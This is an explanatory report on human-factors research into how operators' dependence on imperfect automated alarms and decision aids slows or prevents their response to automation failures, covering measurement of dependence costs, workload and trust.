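# What slow and missed responses to automation failures show about operator dependence

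## What is a dependence cost?

Automated aids monitor equipment, raise alarms and recommend actions for pilots, air traffic controllers, ship crews and other workers. The aids are usually right, but when one is wrong or fails to detect a problem, the person using it sometimes reacts late or misses the problem too. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, attribute part of this loss to dependence on the aid. A dependence cost is how much worse a person handles an event when the automation fails than they would handle the same event with no automation. Without the comparison to unaided work, a slow response might only mean that the event was hard to notice.

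### A simulated flight

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew an unmanned aircraft in a simulator. Each pilot flew to a series of targets and answered questions about what the camera showed there, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. Along the way, the pilot searched the ground for small camouflaged objects. The pilot also monitored gauges that showed the health of the aircraft's systems. Ten times during the experiment, a gauge reading went bad. If the pilot didn't report it within 30 seconds, the screen flashed red and a loud alarm sounded.

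One group of pilots watched the gauges unaided. The other three groups had an auditory alarm meant to sound whenever a reading went bad. One group's alarm was always right. Another's raised three false alarms and missed one of the ten bad readings, and the last group's raised one false alarm and missed three. The pilots knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it tended to make, but not how often it erred.

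An alarm of the last two sorts is imperfect automation, meaning an automated aid or controller that is sometimes wrong, silent when it should sound, or unavailable. The bad gauge reading is a system fault, the event in the equipment or environment that a person or machine should detect. An automation failure is an occasion on which the automation misses a system fault, raises a false alarm, gives wrong advice or stops working. A system fault can occur without an automation failure, as when the alarm announces the fault, and a false alarm is an automation failure without a system fault. The two terms are easy to confuse, partly because Wickens and colleagues, like others in the field, call the bad reading a "system failure".

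The term "automation failure" is still contested. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers have sometimes defined it too narrowly and sometimes too broadly, causing confusion about which failures can properly test a prediction of human performance. This report uses a broad definition, so it matters which kind of failure an experiment staged. When an alarm fails to sound, the operator is in quite a different position than when the automation gives a wrong recommendation.

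### Errors, reliability and the operator's behaviour

An alarm can fail to sound when there is a system fault (a miss) or sound when there is none (a false alarm). Designers trade misses against false alarms by setting the threshold at which the alarm sounds. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) gives the example of an aid that warned pilots of approaching aircraft. At a neutral threshold, the aid made 10 misses and 10 false alarms over 80 aircraft. At a lower threshold, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

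Reliability is the proportion of occasions on which the automation is correct, and it is 75% (60 of 80) for both settings. The figure alone therefore does not show which kind of error the operator has to deal with. Reliability also depends on what the researchers count. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, put the reliability of an air traffic control aid at 80% because it handled 24 of 30 conflicts between aircraft correctly. That figure excludes the 18 near-misses in their scenarios, which were pairs of aircraft that came close without conflicting. Wickens and colleagues called their two imperfect alarms 60% reliable, apparently by counting four errors of either kind against ten system faults.

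Dependence is observable behaviour in which the operator accepts the automation's output, or its silence, in place of their own checking. It has two forms, which Wickens and colleagues take from a model by Meyer. Reliance is assuming that nothing is wrong while the automation is silent. Compliance is acting on its alerts or advice.

Researchers often measure dependence as agreement with the aid, but people can agree with an aid without depending on it. In an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, students kept a drifting ball on target with a joystick while they watched a gauge that was hard to read. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms agreed with 93% of its correct alarms and 35% of its false ones. The 93% is weak evidence of dependence, since a student who ignored the alarm and read the gauge carefully would usually give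 the same answer. Agreement when the aid is wrong is much better evidence. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports a similar gap for an aid that recommended manoeuvring left or right. Participants followed it on 75.3% of the trials where it was correct and on 56.6% of the trials where it was wrong. They were doing some checking of their own, since otherwise the two figures would be about equal.

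Trust is distinct from dependence. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from the behaviour of reliance (their loose term for either form of dependence) because other factors also affect the behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an aid and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

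Workload is the demand that all current tasks place on the operator's limited attention. Wickens and colleagues define it for an operator without automation, which makes sense because an aid takes work away, so an aided pilot and an unaided pilot on the same mission will not feel equally busy. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (2024), on a computerised flight simulator for studying workload, defines it as the costs that a person incurs in completing a task, which is closer to felt strain. To measure a dependence cost, researchers need to match the two groups by task. If they matched them by strain, they would have to give the aided group extra work until both felt the same, and the groups would no longer be doing the same job.

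### Two measures and a formula

Experiments measure how often an operator successfully handles an automation failure and how long the operator takes to respond. In the air traffic study by Griffiths and colleagues, 204 students supervised an aid that either highlighted possible conflicts or resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions failed on six of the 30 conflicts. The study measured return-to-manual accuracy, which is the proportion of those failures in which the student stepped in and prevented the conflict, and return-to-manual response time, which is how long the student took to do so. When an operator monitors gauges with the help of an alarm, the equivalents are the proportion of the alarm's missed system faults that the operator detects and the time from the start of the fault to the operator's report.

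Neither measure is reliable on its own. A fault that nobody reports has no response time, so an operator who catches only the obvious faults can have a fast average. The experimenter also partly decides which responses count as late and which as missed. In the simulated flights, each fault ended after 30 seconds, so a report that would have come at 35 seconds counted as a miss. A slower response is also not always worse. Wickens and Colcombe expected that pilots who delayed their response to a traffic alert might judge the conflict more accurately, because predictions about two flight paths improve as the aircraft get closer.

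The dependence cost compares either measure with the manual baseline, which is performance on the same task, under the same load, with no automation:

*Cost in time = response time when the automation fails − response time in the manual baseline*

*Cost in detection = proportion detected in the manual baseline − proportion detected when the automation fails*

The order of subtraction differs between the two lines so that a positive number means worse performance in both. In a false alarm there is no fault to detect, so the corresponding measure is how much more often the operator wrongly reports one with the aid than without it.

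Here is an invented example. An operator watches a pressure gauge during a busy flight, sometimes with an alarm and sometimes without.

| Condition | Faults detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm (manual baseline) | 90% | 8 seconds |
| Alarm sounds correctly | 100% | 3 seconds |
| Alarm stays silent | 60% | 14 seconds |

The dependence cost is 14 − 8 = 6 seconds in response time and 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points in detection. If the operator had caught 90% of the unannounced faults in 8 seconds, the dependence cost would be zero, even though the operator takes only 3 seconds with a working alarm.

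### Comparisons that answer other questions

Many experiments compare occasions when the automation failed with occasions when it worked. In the invented example that gives 14 − 3 = 11 seconds, almost twice the dependence cost. The difference breaks into two parts:

*Failed − correct = (failed − manual) + (manual − correct)*

The first bracket is the dependence cost, 6 seconds. The second is the 5 seconds that a working alarm saves. The operator loses that benefit whenever the alarm is silent, which is a real disadvantage, but an operator with no alarm never had the benefit.

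*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012) studied whether a genetic difference is associated with resistance to bad computer advice. It has all three conditions: manual decisions, decisions with correct advice, and decisions with wrong advice, from an aid that was right 80% of the time. Participants were slower and less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the effect on accuracy was very large (a partial eta-squared of 0.62, a measure of how much of the variation a factor accounts for). If right advice helped, a gap would appear even if wrong advice did no harm. Comparing the decisions made with wrong advice to the manual ones shows how much of the gap is harm.

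Another problem is that averaging over all the faults in an aided condition can hide the dependence cost. Suppose the invented alarm announces seven faults in every ten. The operator detects all seven and 60% of the other three, or 88% overall. Against a manual baseline of 90%, the alarm looks nearly harmless, but detection of the faults it missed is 30 points lower, and that difference is the dependence cost. The 88% is still useful to someone deciding whether to install the alarm.

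The published averages from the simulated flights appear to be pooled in this way, so they cannot go directly into the formula. When workload was low, pilots with the miss-prone alarm detected every fault and took 3.36 seconds on average, against 7.19 seconds for pilots without an alarm. The 3.36-second average seems to include both the faults that the alarm announced and those it missed, so it would look like a pure gain even if there were a dependence cost on the missed faults.

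Differences in workload can distort a comparison just as much. The unaided pilots took 7.19 seconds when the fault came during simple tracking and 11.46 seconds when it came while they were inspecting a target, so the heavier load added 4.27 seconds with no automation present. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm took 14.77 seconds under the heavier load. Comparing this with the unaided pilots' time under light load gives a difference of 7.58 seconds, more than half of which is due to workload. The proper comparison is with unaided pilots under the heavier load, which gives a difference of 3.31 seconds, though this figure is pooled.

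Comparing two kinds of automation leaves out the manual baseline. Griffiths and colleagues found that students whose aid only highlighted possible conflicts dealt with conflicts the aid missed faster than students whose aid resolved conflicts by itself. But both groups had automation throughout the experimental scenarios and worked manually only during practice, so the result doesn't show whether either group did worse than it would have unaided.

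Even with a proper manual condition, researchers must choose whether to test separate groups or the same people with and without the aid. Wickens and colleagues took their baseline from separate pilots, roughly ten to a group, so chance differences between people affect the comparison. When the same people do both, the arrangement of the trials may matter. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), participants sorted shapes with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or none. The aid made them more efficient, particularly on difficult items, when they worked under one condition at a time. That advantage was less apparent when the conditions came in random order. An unaided trial among aided ones may not be quite equivalent to a period of manual work.

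### From a slow response to a judgement about trust

People seldom report a slow or missed response without interpreting it. Lee and See open their review with accidents, including the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned. They present it as a case of people trusting automation when they should not have. That may well be right, but it requires inferring that the crew failed to respond because they were depending on the automation, that they were depending on it too much, and that they did so because their trust did not match what the system could do. Writers on laboratory results often reason in the same way from a delay of a few seconds, and each step needs its own evidence.

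To infer dependence from a slow or missed response, a researcher needs the manual baseline and preferably some record of how the operator was checking. In the simulated flights, pilots with the miss-prone alarm detected only 58% of the faults under high workload, against 92% for pilots with no alarm. But eye-tracking from quieter stretches of flight showed that they spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, more than the 13.0% of the unaided pilots. Although the eye data cannot rule out that pilots looked less when they were busy, the detection figures alone are not enough to conclude that the alarm led them to stop looking.

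Judging whether dependence is excessive requires a standard for how much dependence is right. Under the standard in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), people should work manually if they can tell faults from normal conditions better than the aid can, and should follow the aid if it is the better judge, even though it will sometimes be wrong. By that standard, an operator can be right to depend on the aid and still incur a dependence cost on a particular fault. According to the same paper, most studies find that people use alarm systems less than they should.

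The word "complacency" tends to hide the need to work out how much monitoring a job requires. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes complacency as monitoring that falls below an optimal or normative rate and leads to a performance failure. The same work observes that researchers have often measured it only as a failure to detect the automation's error or an unacceptably slow response to it. These measures count a miss as complacency before anyone has established the right rate of monitoring for the job.

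A researcher has to measure operators' trust before attributing their excessive dependence to miscalibrated trust. Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Researchers can't infer either from behaviour alone. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) notes that reliance and compliance describe only what people do, and that an inappropriate amount of either can fit conflicting accounts of their trust.

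Griffiths and colleagues measured trust every three minutes, and higher trust did not consistently go with worse responses. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students whose trust had risen above their own average were slower to deal with the next conflict that the automation missed. In the 2025 experiment, students whose trust had risen in the same way prevented more of the missed conflicts. The aid in the 2025 experiment handled 80% of conflicts correctly throughout, and students rated their trust from 1 to 10, but such a scale does not define which rating an 80% reliable aid deserves.

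## How often do operators miss what the automation misses?

Laboratory estimates of how often operators miss problems that the automation also misses range from almost never to about two-thirds of the time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported both extremes in one pair of experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). They presented the results as the first empirical evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Aviation safety staff already used "complacency" to classify incidents, and a NASA coding manual defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is satisfactory. But incident reports can't show how much the automation contributed to a missed problem, because they don't measure how often people miss the same problems when working without it.

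### Monitoring alongside two other tasks

Participants did three tasks in separate windows of a PC flight simulation. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of its window. In the fuel task, they kept two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps that drew from supply tanks, and now and then a pump stopped working for a minute. In the monitoring task, they watched four meters showing engine temperature and pressure. The pointers on the meters moved constantly, normally around the middle of the scale. In a system fault, one pointer shifted away from this normal position.

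*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the first experiment. The 24 participants always did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand, while automation did the monitoring. When the automation detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the shifted pointer and press the key for that meter. After ten seconds the fault corrected itself. The report mentions no signal telling participants that they had missed a fault.

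Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. At high reliability, the automation caught 14 (87.5%, often rounded to 88%) and left two to the participant. At low reliability, it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives the lower level as 52% instead. The automation raised no false alarms, so reliability here means only the proportion of faults it caught.

Some participants worked at one reliability level throughout, half of them at the high level and half at the low. For the others, reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to cause more complacency. They took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that each similar encounter reinforces that view. Automation that is equally reliable in every block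 gives them no reason to revise their view.

As predicted, participants detected more of the faults that the automation missed when its reliability varied (82%) than when it was constant (33%), according to the 2010 review. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the 11 blocks that followed. The detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block in the varying-reliability group and stayed low in the constant-reliability group.

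The researchers could rule out several other explanations. The group that detected more faults was no slower to respond, so it had not gained accuracy by taking more time. Both groups had performed about equally well without automation during practice. The two groups also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, which suggests that the more accurate group had not neglected its other work.

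Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference between high and low constant reliability. This is weak evidence that the level doesn't matter. If the researchers divided the 24 participants evenly, only six people worked at each constant level, which is too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect.

In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and detection was nearly perfect whether reliability was constant or varied. So the shifted pointers were easy enough to see when people had nothing else to do. The people who missed two thirds of them were busy with other tasks and had automation they could expect to catch most of the faults.

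### The cost against manual work

Measuring how much dependence on automation hurts performance requires a comparison with people who do all three tasks by hand. The gap between 33% and 82% doesn't measure this, because both groups had automation. The second experiment doesn't provide a manual baseline for the comparison, because its participants had one task rather than three.

Participants in the first experiment practiced for ten minutes without automation. Parasuraman and colleagues describe detection rates in this period as high and similar in both groups, but they don't give a percentage in the 1992 report. Detection clearly fell under constant reliability, since 33% is not a high rate, but the size of the drop depends on the missing number. With an invented baseline of 80%, the drop would be 80 − 33 = 47 percentage points under constant reliability and 80 − 82 = −2 points, or practically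 nothing, under varying reliability. Because no baseline can exceed 100%, the drop under varying reliability was at most 18 points. It's quite possible that depending on automation of varying reliability didn't reduce detection at all.

The practice period is also an imperfect baseline. During training, the researchers asked participants to give equal attention to the three tasks. Before the automated blocks, they told participants to focus on tracking and fuel management, but also to supervise the monitoring automation because it was not completely reliable. Some of the fall from the practice level may be due to this change in instructions. Everyone heard the same instructions, so they can't explain the difference between constant and varying reliability, but they could make the harm from automation under constant reliability look larger than it was.

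For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers shut the automation off to simulate a total failure. Every participant had the same three tasks and had to detect all 16 faults in each block. The constant-reliability group got better at detecting faults, but still did worse than the group whose automation had varied in reliability. The groups differed only in their earlier experience, so that experience must have affected how they monitored without the automation. The constant-reliability group may have been slow to realise that the automation had stopped, or slow to give up a habit of looking elsewhere.

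A period of automation does not always have this effect. In another study in the 1992 report, participants worked by hand for ten minutes, had one of the three tasks fully automated for ten minutes, then took it back, and repeated this cycle four times. Their performance after taking the task back was not significantly worse than before the automation. They expected the handover and knew that the task was theirs again. With only six people in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss, but it doesn't support the idea that ten minutes without practice ruins a person's ability to spot faults. The misses in the 1993 work are easier to explain by where people directed their attention while the automation was still supposed to be working.

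### Does a more reliable aid lead to more misses?

Later experiments did find that the level of reliability affected detection. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found that people detected more of the automation's failures when its reliability was low than when it was high. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) found the same tendency across a range of reliability levels, but even at the lowest levels, people with automation detected fewer faults than people without it.

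Operators may check a less reliable aid more closely because they trust it less, but they may also detect more of its misses because there are more of them to find. When the total number of faults is fixed, a more reliable aid leaves fewer for the operator. In the 1993 design, a participant with the better aid had two faults to find in a ten-minute block, one with the worse aid had seven, and one with no aid had 16. People tend to miss more events when those events are rare, with or without automation, so this may explain part of the poorer detection seen with reliable aids. Testing a manual group with only two faults per block would separate the two explanations. Parasuraman and colleagues considered the rarity of faults as an explanation for their own data, but dismissed it because participants detected faults no better with seven per block than with two. That reason no longer holds once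 later work finds that detection does differ with reliability.

How often operators miss failures depends on the kind of failure as well as the number. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people supervise several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws the operator to the display, where the error may be obvious, while a miss gives the operator no reason to look there. The ratio suggests that experiments using missed faults will find poorer detection than experiments using false alarms.

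Automation can also get worse gradually, without any single error that stands out. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* measured how far an aid's reliability had to fall before people judged that it was failing. The longer they monitored the aid, the smaller the drop they needed. But an aid that started at 90% reliability had to degrade further than a less reliable one before people reported a problem, and this difference was stable after 80 and 100 trials.

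People can still do better overall with more reliable automation. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey gave four groups an alarm for one of three tasks in a flight simulation, with reliabilities from 68.75% to 93.75%, and compared them with a group that had no alarm. All four did better than the manual group on the task with the alarm, and the group with the most reliable alarm did best. This is compatible with what May and colleagues found, because a reliable alarm makes so few errors that an operator can miss a larger share of them and still do better overall. An operator who always followed the 93.75% alarm would be right on 15 of 16 occasions. Always following the 68.75% alarm would give only 11 right, so an operator would have to catch four of its five errors to do as well.

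### The first failure

The rates so far are averages over many failures, and operators may respond differently to the first. After seeing an aid fail once, an operator knows it can be wrong and may check it more. The first-failure effect is the tendency to handle the first automation failure worse than later ones. If the effect is large, an average over 20 failures will understate how badly people respond to the first, which matters most in practice because a very reliable system may fail only once in an operator's career.

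Lee and Moray (1992) found that a single failure could considerably reduce operators' trust in a system. Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who had experienced failures during training were less complacent when they later used an automated aid. Both findings fit a first-failure effect, although operators who trust a system less may still miss its next failure.

Results from the constant-reliability group in the 1993 work suggest the opposite. Its members each faced either 20 or 70 automation failures over the ten blocks before the total shutdown, yet their detection rate remained poor, possibly because they were unaware of many of the failures and so had no reason to become more watchful. A participant who did not see the pointer shift could not know that the automation had missed it, and the pointer was back in place ten seconds later.

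In the experiment Schuler and Yang report in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, participants received feedback on their performance after every trial. The 41 participants controlled a simulated surveillance drone for 100 short trials. On each trial they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred, and they could switch to a second screen to check four photographs for a human figure, which counted as a threat. They could see only one screen at a time. An aid announced "danger" or "safe". In total, it missed 11 threats and raised nine false alarms.

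Participants checked less as the aid's errors mounted up, the opposite of what we would expect if each failure put them more on their guard. Blind reliance, which means accepting a "safe" message without looking at the photographs, rose from 44% of such messages in the first 25 trials to 65% in the last 25. Participants couldn't tell a wrong "safe" message from a right one without looking, so by the end they were probably failing to catch around two thirds of the threats the aid missed. That is close to the figure for constant reliability in the 1993 work, which used a very different task.

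In return, participants' tracking scores rose from about 156 to 202 while their threat detection scores barely changed, and "safe" was correct 84% of the time. The researchers averaged over 25 trials at a time, so they could have missed a brief rise in checking just after the first error, but the experiment shows that any such rise need not last.

To isolate the first-failure effect, researchers also have to separate the order of a failure from its timing. The first failure in a session comes when the operator has had less practice and is less tired than at later failures. Sanchez and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding reliance on automation*, varied when the aid's errors occurred as well as whether they were misses or false alarms. The order of the errors influenced how people's trust changed. Two operators who have seen the same number of errors may therefore trust the aid differently,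 and it matters whether a first failure comes after five minutes of reliable operation or after two hours. Comparing first failures at different times with unaided performance at the same times would show how much of the effect is due to the automation.

### Few failures or few data

Experimenters have to trade realism for enough failures to measure detection. In the 1993 work, the better automation missed 12 faults an hour and the worse one missed 42, and no airline would accept an engine monitor that missed so many. But frequent failures gave the researchers 20 or more chances to observe each participant before the shutdown, enough to estimate each person's detection rate.

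Experimenters can instead let the automation work perfectly for most of a session and then fail once, as Molloy and Parasuraman did in 1996. The participant meets the failure much as a real operator would, with no recent error as a warning. But each participant then provides only one yes-or-no result, which is whether they detected the failure. Adding a second failure doesn't solve this problem, because the first has already warned the participant.

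Suppose that 20 people each face one automation failure and ten of them detect it. The estimated detection rate is 50%. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample of 20 people to another, is

*√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points*

If half of a group of 20 people detect a failure, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 28% to 72%, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 22 points, to either side. Even if all 20 detected it, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%, because at that rate a group of 20 would still have no misses about one time in 20.

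A dependence cost is harder still to pin down, since it is the difference between two such estimates. Suppose that another 20 people work without automation and 16 of them detect the same fault. The estimated cost is 80 − 50 = 30 points, and its standard error is

*√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points*

The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 58 points. An experiment of this size can barely detect a large harm, and it can't show whether the harm is trivial or enormous. If the true harm were 15 points, most experiments with 20 people per group would fail to detect it, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the automation did no harm.

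Observing many failures per person improves the estimate of a detection rate less than the total count implies, because some people check much more than others and one person's responses aren't independent. With 20 people, going from one failure each to 20 would shrink the margin of error around a 50% detection rate from 22 points to 5 only if all 400 observations were independent. In the last quarter of Schuler and Yang's experiment, 20 of the 41 participants accepted more than 90% of the "safe" messages without looking, while six accepted fewer than 10%. If everyone were as consistent as those 26 people, each person's later responses would add almost nothing to the first, and 400 observations would be little better than 20 for estimating how people in general respond. An average detection rate of 50% could then come from a group in which half the members catch nearly every failure and the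 rest catch almost none.

Each participant can experience only one first failure, so the only real way to estimate the detection rate more precisely is to add participants. Estimating a 50% detection rate to within plus or minus 10 percentage points takes about 96 people in each condition. It is much harder to recruit that many working pilots or air traffic controllers than that many students.

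## Why do the costs appear mainly under high workload?

Operators miss an aid's failures mostly when they are busy with something else. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people with constantly reliable automation missed two thirds of its failures while doing three tasks, but detected nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task. In their review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) put detection without automation in those experiments at over 70%. If that figure is right, dependence on the automation lowered detection by at least 37 percentage points in the three-task experiment.

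The usual explanation is that people must divide their attention between tasks. A pilot can't read a map and the gauges at the same moment, so every extra task leaves less time to look at the others. An alarm on the gauges lets the pilot check them less often and spend longer on the map. This works well until the alarm misses a bad reading. The pilot then has no prompt to look at the gauges before the next routine check, which probably comes later than it would have without the alarm and may come too late.

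Gouraud and colleagues cite several eye-tracking studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often with automation than under manual control, which supports the middle step. They also describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011, whose crew were concentrating on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. The crash illustrates the mechanism but does not provide a measurement of the cost.

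A pilot whose only job is to watch the gauges has nothing more useful to do with the attention that the alarm frees. The pilot may leave the checking to the alarm and still happen to be looking at the gauges when one goes wrong. Good detection under light workload is therefore poor evidence that an operator was not depending on the aid.

### An air traffic task with little competing work

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected a computer aid to make people worse at spotting the conflicts it missed. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a label showing its altitude and speed, and the students had to find any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. This was hard because they had to keep comparing the numbers. They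 also had to report when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see. An event ended after 90 seconds if the student had not reported it.

Half of the students had an aid that displayed a message when two aircraft were at the same altitude. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, one during the first half hour and one near the end. The researchers had warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching them was an important part of the job. The other students worked unaided on the same traffic, so their responses provide a manual baseline for each pair the aid missed.

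| | First missed pair | Last missed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Detected with the aid | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Detected without the aid | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time with the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Average time without the aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The aid made almost no difference to how many of these pairs the students found, and Thackray and Touchstone concluded that the results did not support their hypothesis. But students with the aid took twice as long to find the first pair it missed, a statistically significant delay of 14.1 seconds. Their times also varied much more (a standard deviation of 19 seconds, against 7 without the aid), so a few very slow students account for much of the difference. If the limit had been 30 seconds instead of 90, some of those students would not have found the pair in time.

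By the last pair the aid missed, the students using it were only 2.1 seconds slower than those without it, which was not a significant difference. The gap had narrowed because the unaided students had slowed by almost ten seconds after two hours of comparing altitudes, while the aided students had hardly become any faster. The five-point difference in detection at the end is also weak evidence that the aid did no harm, because with 20 people in each group, its 95% interval runs from about 21 points in the aid's favour to 31 points against it.

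The second task may help explain why the cost was so small. The Xs appeared in the altitude readings, which the students had to compare to find a pair, so looking for Xs kept their eyes on those readings. Both groups noticed the Xs equally quickly and did not slow down over the session, which suggests that the aid did not reduce their general scanning. Thackray and Touchstone instead suggest that the students took their role as the computer's backup seriously and worked hard at it. The two groups rated their effort and attentiveness similarly, which fits either explanation.

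### One failure in a session

Molloy and Parasuraman tested the effect of competing work more directly in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), using automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. Most participants detected the failure when monitoring was their only task, but only about half did when they also had other tasks. This difference isn't a cost of dependence, however, because extra tasks would probably make people without automation miss more faults too.

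The timing of the failure also mattered, since more of the participants with several tasks detected it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. This decline could reflect the vigilance decrement, people's tendency to get worse at watching for rare events as time passes, rather than growing dependence on the automation. Molloy and Parasuraman found the same decline in a third condition, with a simple monitoring task, and in the air traffic study detection fell about equally with and without an aid.

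Participants whose only task was to monitor the complex system did equally well early and late in the session, so half an hour of monitoring doesn't always make people worse at it. Perhaps the task was interesting enough to hold their attention but not so demanding that they missed the failure, though the result doesn't test that explanation.

### Three effects of workload

Extra work slows everyone down, with or without an aid. It may also lead people who have an aid to depend on it more, and it can expose existing dependence by turning a short, harmless delay into a miss.

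An invented example helps separate these effects. Suppose a gauge fault lasts 30 seconds and an operator who looks at the gauge always recognises the fault. Under light workload, an operator without an alarm looks every 5 seconds and an operator with an alarm looks every 10. If the alarm misses a fault, both operators will still catch it, but the one with the alarm will take 5 seconds on average instead of 2.5, since the average delay is half the interval between looks.

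Now suppose extra tasks force both operators to look only a quarter as often. The unaided operator looks every 20 seconds and still catches every 30-second fault. The aided operator looks every 40 seconds and misses a quarter of these faults, because they start and end between two looks.

| Workload and operator | Interval between looks | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Light, no alarm | 5 seconds | 100% |
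| Light, alarm stays silent | 10 seconds | 100% |
| Heavy, no alarm | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Heavy, alarm stays silent, same dependence | 40 seconds | 75% |
| Heavy, alarm stays silent, more dependence | 60 seconds | 50% |

In the fourth row, the aided operator looks half as often as the unaided one, the same ratio as under light workload. By that measure dependence hasn't changed, yet the loss in detection has risen from zero to 25 points. In the last row, the aided operator also depends more on the alarm and looks only a third as often as the unaided one. The loss is now 50 points, 25 from exposure and 25 from the added dependence.

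To measure the general slowing, researchers can compare unaided operators under light and heavy workload. That comparison gave 4.27 seconds in the simulated flights with unmanned aircraft. To find out whether workload increases dependence, they need to record how much people check, using eye-tracking or counts of how often people open the raw data. They can then test whether people with the aid cut back their checking by a larger proportion than people without it. If they don't, but the cost still grows, the extra work has exposed dependence that was already there.

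All this requires an experiment that crosses automation with workload, in which people work both with and without the aid, under both light and heavy load. For detection, the calculation is

*Change in cost = (manual − failed) under heavy load − (manual − failed) under light load*

where "manual" and "failed" are the proportions of faults that people detect without automation and when the automation fails. Subtracting from the manual baseline at each level of workload takes out the misses that extra work would have caused anyway. The remainder combines exposure with any added dependence, so researchers still need the checking record to divide it. Without the unaided groups, all three effects run together. Without the light-load groups, researchers can measure a cost but can't say whether workload had anything to do with it.

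### Does extra work make people depend on automation more?

*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes reasons to expect a harder task to increase dependence and reasons to expect it to reduce dependence. People who find a task difficult may depend on an aid even when they would judge better alone, which Wickens and Dixon compare to clinging to a life preserver made of concrete. But if the aid also makes more errors on the harder task, and the errors are obvious, people may trust and depend on it less.

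In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) reported three experiments in which people could choose whether to use automation. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing two tasks at once, and raising the workload did not change how much they used the automation. It didn't change their confidence in their own ability either, so perhaps the harder version did not feel much harder. In the second, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and automation use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, which used the same task, automation use varied with the workload people perceived.

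Patton's results suggest that people have to notice a change in difficulty before it affects whether they turn to automation. The results are less useful for understanding how people monitor automation, because someone can switch an aid on and still check its work closely, and a busy operator whose alarm is always on doesn't decide when to use it.

### Varying workload and reliability together

Operators under heavy workload have other tasks to attend to, and a reliable aid gives them good reason to focus on those instead of monitoring it. If attention explains the slow and missed responses, the rare failures of a very reliable aid should do the most harm when its operator is busy.

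*Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) reports an experiment that varied reliability directly and workload indirectly. Forty-five participants did four tasks at once in a flight simulation, in five six-minute scenarios that ranged from fully manual to fully automated. The automation was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable, depending on the group. More automation and higher reliability generally improved performance and lowered physiological signs of workload, measured by variation in the time between heartbeats. The level of automation and its reliability did not interact significantly (p = 0.905).

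The missing interaction is weak evidence against the attention account. Every scenario contained the same events, so participants were less busy only when the automation did more of the work, and the experiment could not vary workload independently of automation. Only the automation for the tracking task failed, and an on-screen indicator announced each failure, so participants didn't need to have been watching the automation. The researchers measured workload rather than assuming it, but they could not measure how much unannounced failures harm performance.

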